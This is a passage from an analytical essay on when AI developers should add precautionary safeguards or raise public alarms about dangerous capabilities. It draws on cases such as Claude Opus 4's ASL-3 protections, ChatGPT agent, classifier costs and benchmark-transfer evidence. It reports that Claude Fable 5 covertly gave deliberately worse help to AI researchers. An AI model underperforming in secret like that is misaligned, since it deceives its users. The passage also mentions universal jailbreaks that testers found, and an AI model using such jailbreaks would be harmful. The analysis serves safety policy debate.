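With the credibility term included, the cutoff hardly moves when $L$ becomes 10,000 times larger, because the harm from a later danger that the developer might fail to stop grows by the same factor. If the term is left out, a large enough $L$ justifies an alarm about almost any model. High stakes don't justify ignoring the effect of false alarms on later warnings, because the stakes will be just as high next time. This gives supporters of worst-case assumptions a better answer to the problem of Pascal's mugging than they had before, although they have to give up many of their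 alarms.

The result depends on the two dangers being equally bad. If the later danger is a tenth as bad as the present one, the credibility term shrinks to a tenth, and the cutoff in the main example falls to about 0.5%. A developer therefore has little reason to save its credibility for later if it thinks the current model could be the worst danger it will ever face, but more reason than in the example if it expects several dangers as bad as this one.

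Loss of credibility compounds over a long series of alarms, so a policy that looks very good one decision at a time can be bad overall. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 models had a 1% chance of being dangerous, and the alarms averted 5,000 units of harm at a cost of 1,000. If each false alarm destroys a tenth of the remaining response, and the developer never wins any of it back, then after ten false alarms it gets about 35% of the original response. On average, all 1,000 alarms together avert only about 50 units. Even if every true alarm restored the developer's credibility completely, the total would be about 500 units, half the cost.

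### Alarms that don't depend on persuasion

The credibility term applies only where the alarm works by persuading others. A developer can tighten its own security or filter its own model's answers without convincing a government, and those measures will work just as well next year even if this year's prove unnecessary. For such measures, $d$ is close to zero, and the cutoff goes back to roughly 0.2%.

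It may not be zero, because employees see the false alarms too. If they keep carrying out burdensome measures against dangers that never appear, they may be less careful the next time. Karnofsky's worry about people following the letter of a policy is in effect about this smaller, internal $d$.

Rivals can also copy a practice without accepting the reason for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and is defending his own strategy, so his account may be too favorable. If it is right, some safeguards spread because companies compete for staff, even without agreement on how dangerous a model is.

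The developer can also lose credibility when its alarm is right. If the alarm leads to safeguards and the safeguards work, no disaster happens, and the alarm looks false to most people. An alarm raised in the grey zone, which nobody can prove true or false, looks false to them too. If true alarms reduce credibility as much as false ones, the cutoff in the main example rises only slightly, from 3.1% to 3.2%, because nearly all the alarms near the cutoff are false. But over a long series of alarms, the developer would lose its main way of regaining trust.

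### What silence costs

A developer who stays quiet about a model that then causes a disaster will have trouble getting people to believe its next all-clear or its next alarm. Let $g$ be the share of the later response that it loses after a miss. This adds a cost to silence, and the cutoff becomes

$$p > \frac{\frac{C}{qeL} + dm}{1 + dm + gm}$$

In the main example, the cutoff falls from 3.1% to 2.7% if a miss destroys half of the later response, and to 2.4% if it destroys all of it. The effect is small because, near the cutoff, staying silent leads to a miss about 3 times in 100, while an alarm is false about 97 times in 100. The effect may be even smaller in practice, since governments would probably act after a real disaster without waiting for the developer's advice.

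Staying silent does much more harm if the developer had promised to raise the alarm, because people then see a broken promise whether or not the model is dangerous. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic did this kind of harm when it dropped its earlier commitments, and that this made trust and coordination harder among AI developers and between them and governments. If breaking the promise reduces the later response by the same tenth as a false alarm does, the two losses cancel and the cutoff drops back to about 0.2%.

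The worry that false alarms undermine later warnings is a stronger argument against making a strict promise than against keeping one. Karnofsky holds a similar view, since he thinks the mistake was giving people the impression of a binding promise. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Habryka says that Anthropic was right to abandon a policy it could not carry out, but that people should still hold it accountable for breaking its word.

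### Whether people would believe a company that stopped

Critics of Karnofsky's argument think he drew the wrong lesson from the grey zone. One commenter under his post writes that if nobody can measure the risk well enough to agree on it, the companies can't know whether they are acting safely. That seems a reason for more caution, yet Anthropic responded by giving up its red lines. Karnofsky replies that stricter commitments aren't necessarily less reckless, and that the new policy leaves the company better placed to reduce risk worldwide. The two are partly addressing different questions. The commenter is mostly concerned with what a company should do with a model it doesn't understand, while Karnofsky's point about crying wolf is about whether anyone else would follow.

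Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Chris Painter of METR, in comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, worries about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A company might remain unsure whether its model is dangerous until the harm has already begun.

Other critics dispute that people would ignore a pause. They argue that a company's decision to stop would itself be strong evidence of danger. Any company can issue a frightening statement, and people suspect that some do it for publicity, but very few would give up billions in revenue and a leading position unless they believed their own warnings. These critics expect that a pause of even a few months would alarm governments and put heavy pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow.

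This is a good argument that the company is sincere, but people also have to decide whether it is right. They learn less from a stop if the company stops more readily. Suppose outsiders think there is a 1% chance that a new model is dangerous. One company stops only on strong evidence, so it stops for half of all dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones. If it stops, outsiders should raise their estimate to about 34%. Another company assumes that benchmark skill transfers fully to the real world, so it stops for every dangerous model and 20% of harmless ones. If it stops, outsiders should raise their estimate only to about 5%. The second company catches twice as many dangerous models, but each stop is much weaker evidence of danger, even though the company is just as sincere and makes the same sacrifice.

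A company can make up for this by showing its evidence. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without showing its evidence. Its short statement said he had not been consistently candid with the board but gave no details. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. A company that stopped because of a benchmark score would have to explain why the score was frightening, which it could not do very well in the grey zone.

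A developer's credibility when it raises an alarm also depends partly on what it did beforehand, including what its leaders said in public. I.M.J. McInnis, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that Anthropic treats political will as something that just happens to it. If Anthropic's leaders had spent years telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable, a pause would look less like a strange act of self-harm.

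On November 30, 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which was a small test of how people react to such a decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose by about 7% when the market opened, so investors, at least, did not treat the delay as harmful to the company. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed Anthropic's calls for guardrails.

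The delay was much shorter than the slowdown Karnofsky had in mind, which might have lasted years. Amodei also said that no incident had prompted it. He did not claim that any particular model was dangerous, so nobody could later accuse him of a false alarm. A rise in the share price shows that investors thought the company could afford the delay, or even that it was good for the business, but it is little evidence that they now took the danger more seriously.

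Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of its beliefs. He calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If a company said this and then stopped, it would be hard to ignore, because it would be acting against its interests and its stated view. But it would also have stayed quiet about every model whose danger was merely hard to rule out, including any that were in fact dangerous.

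## The case for early safeguards without a claim of danger

A company can add safeguards to a model early, say plainly that it has not shown the model to be dangerous, and hold back its most burdensome measures and strongest warnings until it has better evidence. This lets the company be cautious where it can act alone, while limiting the risk that false alarms will lead the people it needs to persuade to doubt its later warnings.

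The earlier cutoffs were about a 0.2% chance of danger for a developer's own safeguards and 3.1% for a public alarm. If a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, the developer should therefore add safeguards without raising a public alarm.

Similar arithmetic can tell a developer how far to go. Suppose it can choose between a narrow safeguard, which costs $C_1$ and averts a share $e_1$ of the loss $L$, and a broader one, which costs $C_2$ and averts $e_2$. The broader one is worth its extra cost when

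$$p > \frac{C_2 - C_1}{(e_2 - e_1)L}$$

Suppose the loss $L$ is 1,000. A filter for questions about weapons costs 1 and averts 50% of the loss, while a block on all of biology costs 10 and averts 60%. The developer should go from the filter to the full block only if the chance of danger is above 9%. At 1%, it should install the filter and leave the rest of biology unblocked.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic set the main precedent in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy required these protections for any model the company had not yet shown to be far enough below its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so uncertainty alone could trigger them.

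Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company decided to apply the protections to its next top model whether or not tests showed a need. Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold, but had seen some improvement on tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons. It wanted the protections to be ready before they were necessary, and wanted to start early because it expected to have to refine them.

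Opus 4's results strengthened the case. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the stand-in tasks, including ones about acquiring a virus, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 and was still evaluating whether the model required it. The company ruled out a need for the next level, ASL-4, and found that Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model of the same generation, did not come close to the ASL-3 threshold.

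The new measures were fairly narrow. The most important were classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block the harmful ones. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, and at first they covered only biological weapons. Experts had told the company that most of the danger lay in long, repeated help with a difficult process, so the classifiers did not aim to hide single facts such as sarin's chemical formula. Anthropic also offered rewards for reports of universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get around a model's protections. It protected the model's weights from theft with more than 100 security controls.

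Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. It gave no date for reaching a conclusion.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use a computer to complete tasks. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI did so although "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

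The company's main reason for adding safeguards early was that small improvements add up. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold, and each new one was only a little better than the last. A developer that waits for an obvious leap may never see one, even as its models cross the threshold. This reasoning is a good answer to the worry that danger could grow too gradually for developers to notice.

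The evidence about the agent was mixed. It did no better than earlier models on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested it on ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent got four right, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven experts who spent a few hours with the agent thought it could greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience, but they found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

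OpenAI also had novices take hour-long quizzes about producing anthrax or abrin, a plant poison. On abrin, they averaged 44.7% with search engines and other ordinary resources and 50.5% with the agent. On anthrax, they averaged 37.8% and 36.9%, respectively. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, so the study could easily have missed a modest one.

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision in posts quoted in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025). He wrote that nobody could say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without thorough safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting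 without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers.

In August OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way, with even less evidence that it was more dangerous than its predecessors. SecureBio found it broadly similar to o3. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the model "remains on the cusp" and that the company took the step "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates.

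Both companies therefore counted practice as a benefit, which the decision rule has so far left out. Let $m$ again be the chance of an equally bad danger later, and let $b$ be the share of that later loss that the experience averts. Adding safeguards now is worthwhile when

$$p\,eL + m\,bL > C$$

With $L$ at 1,000, $m$ at 30% and $b$ at 1%, practice is worth 3 units, more than the safeguards' cost of 1, even if the current model is certain to be harmless. The argument may be too broad, because it would justify restricting almost any model. A developer can also get some of the practice by testing its filters privately, without blocking any customer. But private tests don't show how millions of people will use a model, or how many of them a filter will annoy.

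Precautionary safeguards also have to work. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that OpenAI's case for releasing the agent rested, for the first time, on its safeguards and not just on the model's lack of dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven, but the testers could easily have missed others.

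### What the safeguards cost

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) gives the first detailed figures for the kind of classifier that Anthropic later put on Opus 4. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 380 in every 100,000 requests, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. If one request in 100,000 came from somebody trying to build a weapon, the classifiers would turn away roughly 380 harmless requests to stop that one.

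An average refusal rate doesn't show how much more false alarms affect some users than others. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from a broad exam-style benchmark but 26.05% of graduate-level chemistry questions, about 17 times the rate. A chemistry researcher would therefore be wrongly flagged far more often than a student. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, though they also need more computing. By the time it released Opus 4, Anthropic said it had reduced false positives significantly and described the extra computing as "moderate", but it gave no new figures.

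OpenAI screened ChatGPT agent's answers about biology in two stages. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decided whether each answer was safe to show. In OpenAI's test on deliberately difficult examples, the second stage caught about 84% of the content it was supposed to block, but about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. The error rate on ordinary traffic may be very different. OpenAI said it had accepted more mistaken blocks to miss fewer dangerous answers.

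These error rates don't capture all the legitimate research that the safeguards block. OpenAI's rules also blocked detailed help with growing or modifying viruses, and the company acknowledged that such help can serve vaccine research. When the monitor stops a vaccine researcher from getting this help, it is correctly applying the rules, so the block doesn't count as an error, and even a perfectly accurate classifier could stop a lot of legitimate work.

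For that reason both companies set up access programmes. Anthropic's ASL-3 rules allowed vetted organizations to get exemptions from some of the blocks, and OpenAI planned a less restricted version of its agent for approved customers in fields such as biodefence. These programmes reduce the burden of the safeguards but shift some of it to applicants, who have to prove that they are legitimate. A large drug company can do this fairly easily, but a graduate student or an independent security researcher may find it much harder.

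The restrictions became much broader with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* explains that when the classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model answers it. At launch, this applied to most requests about biology and chemistry. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic admitted that they were stricter than ideal. The 5% figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.38 points, because one session can contain many requests and an answer from a weaker model is better than a refusal.

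Anthropic did claim that Fable 5 was dangerous. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company's tests showed that the model could significantly help a malicious user. Fable's restrictions were therefore not purely precautionary, but they do show the disruption caused by blocking a whole subject when a developer can't yet separate harmless requests from dangerous ones. Anthropic says it could instead have delayed general access by weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. It judged that a crude block would disrupt its users' work less overall than having no model at all, though biologists bore most of the disruption.

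The safeguards then quickly became less disruptive for most people. In August Anthropic reduced how often Fable handed biology questions to a weaker model by about 85%, so users could ask about lab results and symptoms with far fewer interruptions. But Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use Fable for much of their work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a similar change in cybersecurity. People using the company's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, and the model could now look for flaws in software. It still could not write code to exploit those flaws or run penetration tests, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses.

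Professionals who needed these abilities had to apply for Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions. At launch, only a set of American organizations had access, and Anthropic was still preparing to enrol most life scientists. An 85% reduction in blocked questions about health would have done little to help a virologist outside the United States.

Early safeguards can also reduce privacy and trust. Anthropic began storing business customers' data from its most capable models for 30 days to investigate misuse. With Fable 5.1, it announced a system, developed with more than 100 of these customers, that lets them keep the data in their own cloud storage.

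Fable 5 also had a hidden restriction at first, according to *Behold Mythos!* in the newsletter The Batch. The model gave deliberately worse help to people building advanced AI, without telling them. Researchers were furious, and Anthropic soon replaced this with an open refusal or a visible switch to the weaker model. A company doesn't have to claim that its model is dangerous, but it should tell people when it restricts what the model will do.

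### Warning levels between thresholds

A yes-or-no threshold gives a developer little guidance on how strong its precautions should be. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. It treated Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, as having reached the first but not the second. Even so, the company blocked much more biology than the narrow set of weapons questions its earlier classifiers covered.

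One reason was a test in which the model had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a simple virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The model outperformed specialized AI models. That ability could be useful for designing a dangerous virus, but it would help with only one of many steps. Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5.1 was more capable but still short of the higher threshold, and kept the same safeguards.

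A 2026 proposal would fill this gap with intermediate warning levels. The existing thresholds would stay as red lines, and below them companies would set triggers for separate bottlenecks, the difficult steps that hold up a would-be attacker. Each trigger would use something a company can measure, such as how quickly people complete a step with the model's help or how often an expert has to correct the model. Companies would commit to the triggers before seeing the results, so they would have less room to explain away inconvenient results.

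The proposal's main argument is that thresholds based on a finished weapon bias companies towards finding that a model has not crossed them. Testers need evidence that the model can help with the whole process to show that it has crossed the threshold, but they can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to a single missing or doubtful step. Nobody can ethically test the process from beginning to end, so at least one step is nearly always in doubt.

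A simple calculation shows how large this bias could be. Suppose that making a weapon takes $n$ steps, that a model can help with all of them, and that testers have a chance $r$ of confirming its ability at each one. If the tests are independent, the chance of confirming every step is $r^n$. If $r$ is 90%, testers would correctly find that the model had crossed the threshold only 43% of the time with eight steps and 28% of the time with 12.

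A missing step can also be a good reason for reassurance, because an attacker has to complete every step. If a model really can't help with growing a virus, and the attacker can't learn how elsewhere, the model's skill at designing one may not matter. The bias comes from treating a step that testers couldn't confirm as one the model can't do. Anthropic's ASL-3 rule avoided much of this problem by requiring safeguards unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. The bias does much more harm where a company acts only after finding that a model has reached the threshold.

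Parts of the idea already have support among developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) recommends testing bottlenecks such as acquiring materials, fixing failed laboratory procedures and releasing the weapon. It notes that several companies have tiered thresholds that trigger action well before the risk becomes intolerable. Microsoft has medium, high and critical levels that depend on how skilled the user is and whether the weapon is new. But nearly all the companies' thresholds depend on words such as "significant" or "meaningful", which the Forum admits leave a lot to judgment. The 2026 proposal would replace some of that judgment with numbers but doesn't specify them.

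More triggers would also mean more false alarms. If a company monitors five bottlenecks and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, a harmless model has about a 23% chance of setting off at least one trigger. That is tolerable if the first response is a closer look or a narrow filter, but not if any single trigger could block a whole field of research.

### Publishing a range for transfer

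A company could also publish a range for how much benchmark skill it thinks carries over to real work. In 2025 Anthropic said it couldn't rule out danger and OpenAI said its models were on the cusp, but an outsider couldn't tell from either statement whether the chance of danger was 1% or 40%. With a range, the company could tie different responses to its top, middle and bottom.

Take the hypothetical threshold of 40 hours of real work, and suppose the company thinks $k$ is between 0.25 and 1, with a best guess of 0.5. If benchmark horizons double every seven months, its responses might follow this schedule:

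| Benchmark horizon | Months since the first response | Estimated real horizon | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 0 | 10 to 40 hours, best guess 20 | Add safeguards and call them precautionary |
| 80 hours | 7 | 20 to 80 hours, best guess 40 | Share the evidence with governments and other developers |
| 160 hours | 14 | 40 to 160 hours, best guess 80 | Warn the public and ask others to act |

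A developer who assumes full transfer and treats every alarm alike would do all three at the start. Under the schedule, the developer adds safeguards just as early but waits to warn the public until even the lowest estimate reaches the threshold. The schedule also makes the developer easier to hold to account. If later studies put $k$ at 0.1, outsiders can see how much the developer overestimated the danger.

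The schedule's usefulness depends on how well the company estimates the range for $k$. If $k$ could be anywhere from 0.05 to 2, the first response would come at a benchmark score of 20 hours and the last at 800, more than three years later at the same pace. A company could also choose a low range to delay an expensive response. Outside reviewers would need to see how it reached its estimate, and a government might reasonably want to hear about the danger before the company's best guess reached the threshold.

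### How outsiders read a precaution

The middle view works best if people can tell a precaution from a warning. Many readers would have had trouble doing so after OpenAI's decision in July 2025. The headline on Nolan's article said that ChatGPT agent "has the ability" to help develop biological weapons, although the article explained that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) also presented the decision as a warning, and Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* called it an alarm in its title but quoted the company's caveat underneath. Coverage of the ASL-3 decision was similar. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* describes a TIME article that said evaluators had found that Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons.

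Journalists and OpenAI shared responsibility for the confusion. Barak also wrote that "the risk is very real". OpenAI labeled a model High without having found that it met the definition of High, so readers had to read beyond the label to learn that the company was unsure. OpenAI could have used a separate label for precautionary cases.

The misunderstanding weakens the case for a precaution, but probably not enough to defeat it. In the repeated-alarm rule, a false public alarm destroyed a tenth of the later response, which raised the cutoff to 3.1%. If half the audience mistakes a precaution for an alarm, the average loss is a twentieth, and the cutoff for adding the safeguards is about 1.7%. If only a tenth of the audience makes the mistake, the cutoff is about 0.5%. Clear wording can therefore make safeguards worthwhile for models that are less likely to be dangerous. However, a few headlines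 can't show how many people were misled or whether any of them trusted the next warning less.

Outsiders also have some reason to read precautions as warnings. Anyone who read OpenAI's precaution about Astra that way turned out to be right within four weeks.

### Lifting a precaution

A company that adds safeguards because it is uncertain should say what would make it remove them. More than nine months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic was still in what Karnofsky calls the grey zone. A company in that position can wait indefinitely if it has neither a deadline nor a rule for inconclusive results.

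Keeping a safeguard in place longer than expected can change whether it was worth adopting. If it costs 1 unit a year and the company expects to need it for a year, the cutoff in the main example is 0.2%. If it stays in place for ten years, it costs 10 units, and the cutoff rises to 2% unless the longer protection also prevents more harm.

The wording of thresholds can make safeguards harder to remove. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Anthropic's threshold at the time compared a model's help with what people could find online in 2023, while OpenAI's compared it with the tools available in 2021. A fixed year prevents a company from excusing a dangerous model because other tools have become dangerous too. But an old model will always look helpful next to the internet of 2021, even when anyone can download a better one and restricting the old one no longer protects anybody. The Forum suspects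 that fixed baselines may prove too inflexible in the long run. A company could use the fixed year to decide when to add safeguards and currently available tools to decide whether to lift them.

A review date would force the company to make that decision. The company might promise to publish its latest evidence after six months and either narrow the safeguards or explain why it was keeping them. This is safer than an automatic expiry date, which would remove the safeguards even if the company still couldn't rule out danger. The review should also take place before the danger becomes real. In the example where $k$ is 0.25, new models actually reach the danger threshold after 14 months, so a review at 18 months would mostly concern a danger that already existed.

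Without a fixed review date, a company will tend to revisit the restrictions that annoy the most customers. Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology filters within about two months of launch, which mainly helped people with everyday health questions. Professional biologists had to wait for an access programme. Their requests carry more risk, which is the reason Anthropic gives, but there are also far fewer biologists to complain.

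## How far benchmark scores overstate dangerous capability

A company needs measurements before it can publish a range for $k$, the share of benchmark skill that carries over to real work. Nobody can measure $k$ for a real biological attack, so the evidence comes mostly from ordinary programming, one large laboratory trial and a few simulated computer networks. The gap between benchmark skill and practical performance is wide in some of these fields and hard to find in others.

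### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can judge code by running automated tests on it, the method most software benchmarks use, or by asking the project's maintainers whether they would accept it.

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 checked an AI agent's code with both automated tests and manual review. The agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it could not see, 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions closely and found none that the projects could have accepted as they stood.

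Four of those 15 had passed the tests. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole task. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. Only one failed to do what the task asked.

How much the automatic tests overstated the model's ability depends on how good the code has to be. They overstated it greatly if the code has to be good enough for a careful project to accept, but if it only has to work, they were wrong about one of four submissions, a tiny sample. For many attacks, the code only has to work once, and a criminal doesn't care whether malware is well documented.

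METR had taken the tasks from an earlier trial, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. Many of the tasks in that trial took a person about an hour, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was also about an hour. Anyone who assumed that benchmark skill transfers fully to real work would have expected the tools to save a lot of time.

METR (2026) followed up in March with a larger study. It paid four maintainers to review 296 submissions by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software faults. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code. They approved only 68% of a set of human fixes that the projects had accepted, so METR adjusted the models' results for the reviewers' strictness. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected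 roughly half of the models' submissions that passed the automatic tests.

The models had one attempt each and, unlike a human programmer, no chance to respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and it does not claim the models lacked the ability. An attacker willing to correct a model's first draft would probably lose much less than half.

One likely reason for the gap is that companies train models on huge numbers of tasks that a program can mark, because the models can learn from each mark. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR, points out that any automatically marked benchmark therefore resembles the models' training exercises. To build one that doesn't overstate real performance at all, testers would need more realistic exercises than the AI companies have. Newsroom America reports that this kind of training is harder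 to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. In METR's tests of November 2026, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Messy tasks and unfamiliar code

Kwa and colleagues measured how much messiness, the features of real work that benchmarks leave out, lowers models' performance. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point on their 16-point messiness scale lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

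Their other results allow a rough conversion of this into hours. A model's 80% horizon was about five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which fixes the steepness $\beta$ of the success curve. At the middle of the curve, success changes by $\beta/4$ for each unit of the natural logarithm of task length. One point of messiness therefore has about the same effect as multiplying the task's length by 1.5:

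$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 5} \approx 0.86, \qquad e^{\,0.081 \times 4/0.86} \approx 1.5$$

Raising a task's messiness score from 3.2, the average for the set, to 8 would shorten a model's horizon about sixfold, so $k$ would be about 1/6. Writing a good research paper might score 12, which by the same arithmetic gives a $k$ of about 1/27. The 1/27 figure is not much better than a guess, because no task in the set was nearly that messy.

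The effect may also be smaller than it looks. Messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation left after accounting for task length. Kwa and colleagues also chose the 16 messiness features partly because they expected models at the time to struggle with them, which makes a strong effect more likely.

They also found that models' success rates on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, in both the messier and the tidier group. The gap therefore may not protect people for long.

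The same team's comparison of contractors and maintainers suggests a similar or larger gap. The team timed both groups on four issues in its own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The sample is small, one contractor worked on a slightly different version of the issue, and another spent 113 minutes on a fix that still needed changes. The largest ratio came from a request to add simple comments to ten files. A maintainer did it in five minutes, a contractor took 93, and three models from 2024 failed at it in about 30 attempts.

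These ratios compare two groups of people, so they don't measure $k$ directly. But the models' results matched the contractors' times, so a model that can do 90 minutes of a contractor's work can do what a maintainer finishes in 5 to 18 minutes. For this reason alone, $k$ could plausibly lie between 1/18 and 1/5 for a threshold about replacing experienced staff. This discount doesn't apply to a threshold about an intruder in an unfamiliar network.

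### Research at AI organizations

The programming results above come from models released in 2025 or earlier. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they would not have caught many of these faults by checking their own work.

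Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. This fits what Kwa and colleagues found a year and a half earlier, that models do about as well as a skilled person who is new to the job.

Epoch's results also show that $k$ can differ between models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A company that estimated $k$ from one model and applied it to the other would have made a large error.

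In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given in its own research that would take a person two to four hours. Since 46% is just under half, the agents' 50% horizon on this work was probably a little over two hours. By May, METR had already measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If OpenAI's agents would have done at least that well on METR's tasks, $k$ was at most about 1/7.

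In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) calculates a much wider gap. He compares the 80%-success horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work with the horizons that benchmark scores imply for the same models. The benchmark figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, so $k$ would be about 1/33 for OpenAI and 1/41 for Google.

These numbers are the most striking available, but also among the least reliable. METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so Naam estimated the benchmark figures by converting Epoch's index into hours. The tasks that staff give to agents may also be unrepresentative, for example because people do the easy ones themselves or give up on the hopeless ones. Naam is right that the gap is large, but the ratio could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

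Even within one company, agents' success rates vary widely by task, which a single figure doesn't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

### Beginners in a laboratory

In biology, quick tests are especially unlike real lab work. A model can take only seconds to answer a question about growing cells, but a beginner who follows the answer still has to keep the dish sterile, notice when something looks wrong, and describe the problem well enough for the model to help.

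*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. Anthropic's models, by contrast, pass most of the company's quick biology tests. The trial used models from around the time Anthropic and OpenAI turned on their precautionary safeguards, so it is good evidence that models of that generation did not make beginners competent virologists.

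The trial is weaker evidence that the models gave no help at all. If it had two equal groups and 5% of the people without AI finished the tasks, the models would have had to raise that rate to about 20% for the trial to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The trial would usually miss an increase from 5% to 10%, even though that would double the number of successful novices.

Small improvements can also compound over a long process. If a model makes each of eight independent steps 10% more likely to succeed, the whole process becomes about 2.1 times as likely to succeed. A study of 153 people would be too small to detect a 10% improvement in any one step.

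The trial's other limitation is that it tested mid-2025 models. By June 2026, Anthropic had concluded from its own tests that Claude Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user. If Anthropic is right, its May 2025 precaution came about 13 months early. The later tests may also overstate real ability, since no company checks its conclusion by having someone build a weapon. But the trial's null result is weak evidence against a finding about a model released a year later.

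A transfer factor in hours is of little use here, because the thresholds concern how much a model improves a person's chances. A better measure is

$$u = \frac{\text{success rate with the model}}{\text{success rate with other tools}}$$

A $u$ of 1 means no uplift, and a biology quiz provides almost no information about $u$. A model could answer every question correctly and still not help a beginner whose experiments fail because of clumsy technique or a contaminated sample. The same model might help a graduate student a great deal. Similarly, the experts who tried ChatGPT agent judged that it could greatly help people with laboratory experience.

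### Attacks on a simulated company

In cybersecurity, the gap between benchmark scores and real-world capability has become much harder to find. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practicing attacks. The institute had hardened this one and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run that finished, and did original security research to manage it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168.

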